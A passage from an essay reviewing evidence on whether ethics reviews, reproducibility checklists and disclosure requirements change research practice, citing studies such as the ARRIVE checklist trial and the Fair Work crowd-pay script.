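There is some evidence for both. *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, covers the first 41 proposals to go through Stanford's review of that name. In a survey, 58% of the applicants said the process had influenced the design of their project. This is self-reported, and the applicants needed the reviewers' approval to get funding, which is a much stronger incentive than a form. RedHOT is a more concrete case, because its makers tightened the conditions for using the dataset after conference reviewers raised concerns.

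Checklists also seem to improve reporting. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 responses to an earlier reproducibility checklist. Papers contained more of the requested technical details after conferences introduced the checklist. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful researchers write better papers, but authors who know about the pattern have a reason to tick "yes" whenever they can.

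The best experiment on reporting checklists comes from animal research. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomized 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, so that only some authors had to complete a checklist. No published paper in either group complied fully with the guidelines. The checklist improved reporting on only one item, how the animals were housed and cared for, which rose from 52% to 74% of papers. Because the editors did not enforce the answers, the trial is stronger evidence against checklists that nobody checks than against those that reviewers use.

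Disclosure can even make conduct worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A research team might similarly feel that mentioning possible bad cases is enough to deal with them. Nobody has shown that this happens with ethics statements, and building a medical dataset is very different from advising a stranger about coins.

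None of these studies compares annotators' wages before and after a conference began asking about them, or counts the patients protected by better disclosure. Such a study is becoming easier to do. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the conference and its sister meetings would publish each accepted paper's completed checklist, so that anyone could compare the answers with the paper and annotators could check what a team wrote about their pay.

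Disclosures that require measurement are probably the hardest to replace with boilerplate. Anyone can write that pay was fair, and a language model can produce a whole ethics statement in seconds. To report an hourly wage, a team has to time the work, and it may then discover that the wage is too low. The DialMed team built its own annotation tool, which could have recorded the time spent on each conversation.

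Software can also correct low pay directly, without relying on disclosure. Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein (2019) describe a script called Fair Work that researchers can add to a crowd-work task with one line of code. It asks workers how long the task took and pays a bonus to anyone who earned less than $15 an hour. Workers could exaggerate their time, so the script compares their answers.
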